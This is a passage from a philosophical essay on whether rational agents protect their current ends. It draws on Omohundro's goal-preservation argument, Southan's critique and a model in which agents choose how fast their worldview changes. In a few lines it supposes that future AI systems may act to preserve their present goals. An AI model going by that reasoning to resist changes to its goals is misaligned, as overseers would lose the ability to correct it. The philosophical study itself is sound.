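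Who is right depends on what the agent wants. If Ronya wants cake only as long as she feels like having it, she loses nothing by ceasing to want it. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue, an unpainted wall is a bad outcome by her present standard, even if she won't mind it tomorrow. If her utility function assigns 1 to a blue wall and 0 to an unpainted one, pressing the button has a utility of 1 and not pressing it has 0. Gandhi is in the same position, since he wants people not to die, and ceasing to care about their deaths wouldn't prevent them.

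So for an agent with a utility function over outcomes, failing to protect an end can be a mistake. Southan and colleagues are right that this doesn't follow from the rule that an agent should take the means to whatever ends it has at the time. It follows from the stronger rule that an agent should maximise its present utility function over the whole future. In the same discussion, another commenter suggests that future AI systems will probably follow the stronger rule, partly because people roughly do. Southan accepts that this is plausible but replies that it is an assumption about what the systems will be like. But Omohundro's argument was supposed to apply to any rational agent, however alien.

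Capable agents might also lack fixed ends for more ordinary reasons. A machine that cared only about how many paperclips it made in the next minute would have no reason to protect its interest in paperclips after that. A system's ends may also drift as it learns, without the system deciding to change them. People sometimes abandon an ultimate end because they stop believing it is worth having. Southan imagines someone who has consistency among their values as an ultimate end, and later decides that consistency doesn't matter in itself. On the value-based view, that person might be correcting a mistake. The realistic agent can't correct such a mistake for that reason, because it judges any change by the end that would need correcting.

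### Can people choose λ?

If λ determines whether a person will change her ends, it matters whether she can choose λ too. In their appendix, Bernheim and colleagues let the consumer choose next period's λ along with her next worldview. When she chooses a worldview that still clearly favours what she is doing now, she also chooses the highest λ available, to slow later changes in her worldview.

For example, suppose the lawyer can raise her λ from 0.9 to as much as 0.95. Her best plan is to keep a weight of about 0.69 on ambition and raise λ to 0.95. Her next selves will reduce the weight to about 0.63, then to 0.5 and finally to 0. She will spend three periods at the firm instead of one before moving to the country. With δ = 0.5, this raises her total score from 2.4 to about 2.5.

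Someone with a high λ may also refuse to lower it. Suppose the person who is undecided between the two churches has a λ of 0.75 and could reduce it to 0.25. Her next self would then convert and join one of the churches. Her present self scores that at 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5 per period, so she would rather stay as she is. Gandhi would have the same objection to a pill that didn't change his attitude to murder but made him willing to take the original pill the next day.

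These people can be said to choose a utility function even though they all follow the same formula throughout. Their present worldview is part of the formula, so when it changes, their ranking of possible futures can change too. The ambitious lawyer, for example, has chosen to become someone with different preferences about her whole future. She would rather stay at the firm half contented for ever than move to the country, but her half-contented self would rather move.

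She makes that choice, and any choice of a new λ, using the worldview and λ she already has. The regress argument therefore implies that her first λ came from something other than her own choice, such as her temperament or upbringing. A machine's first λ might come from its designer.
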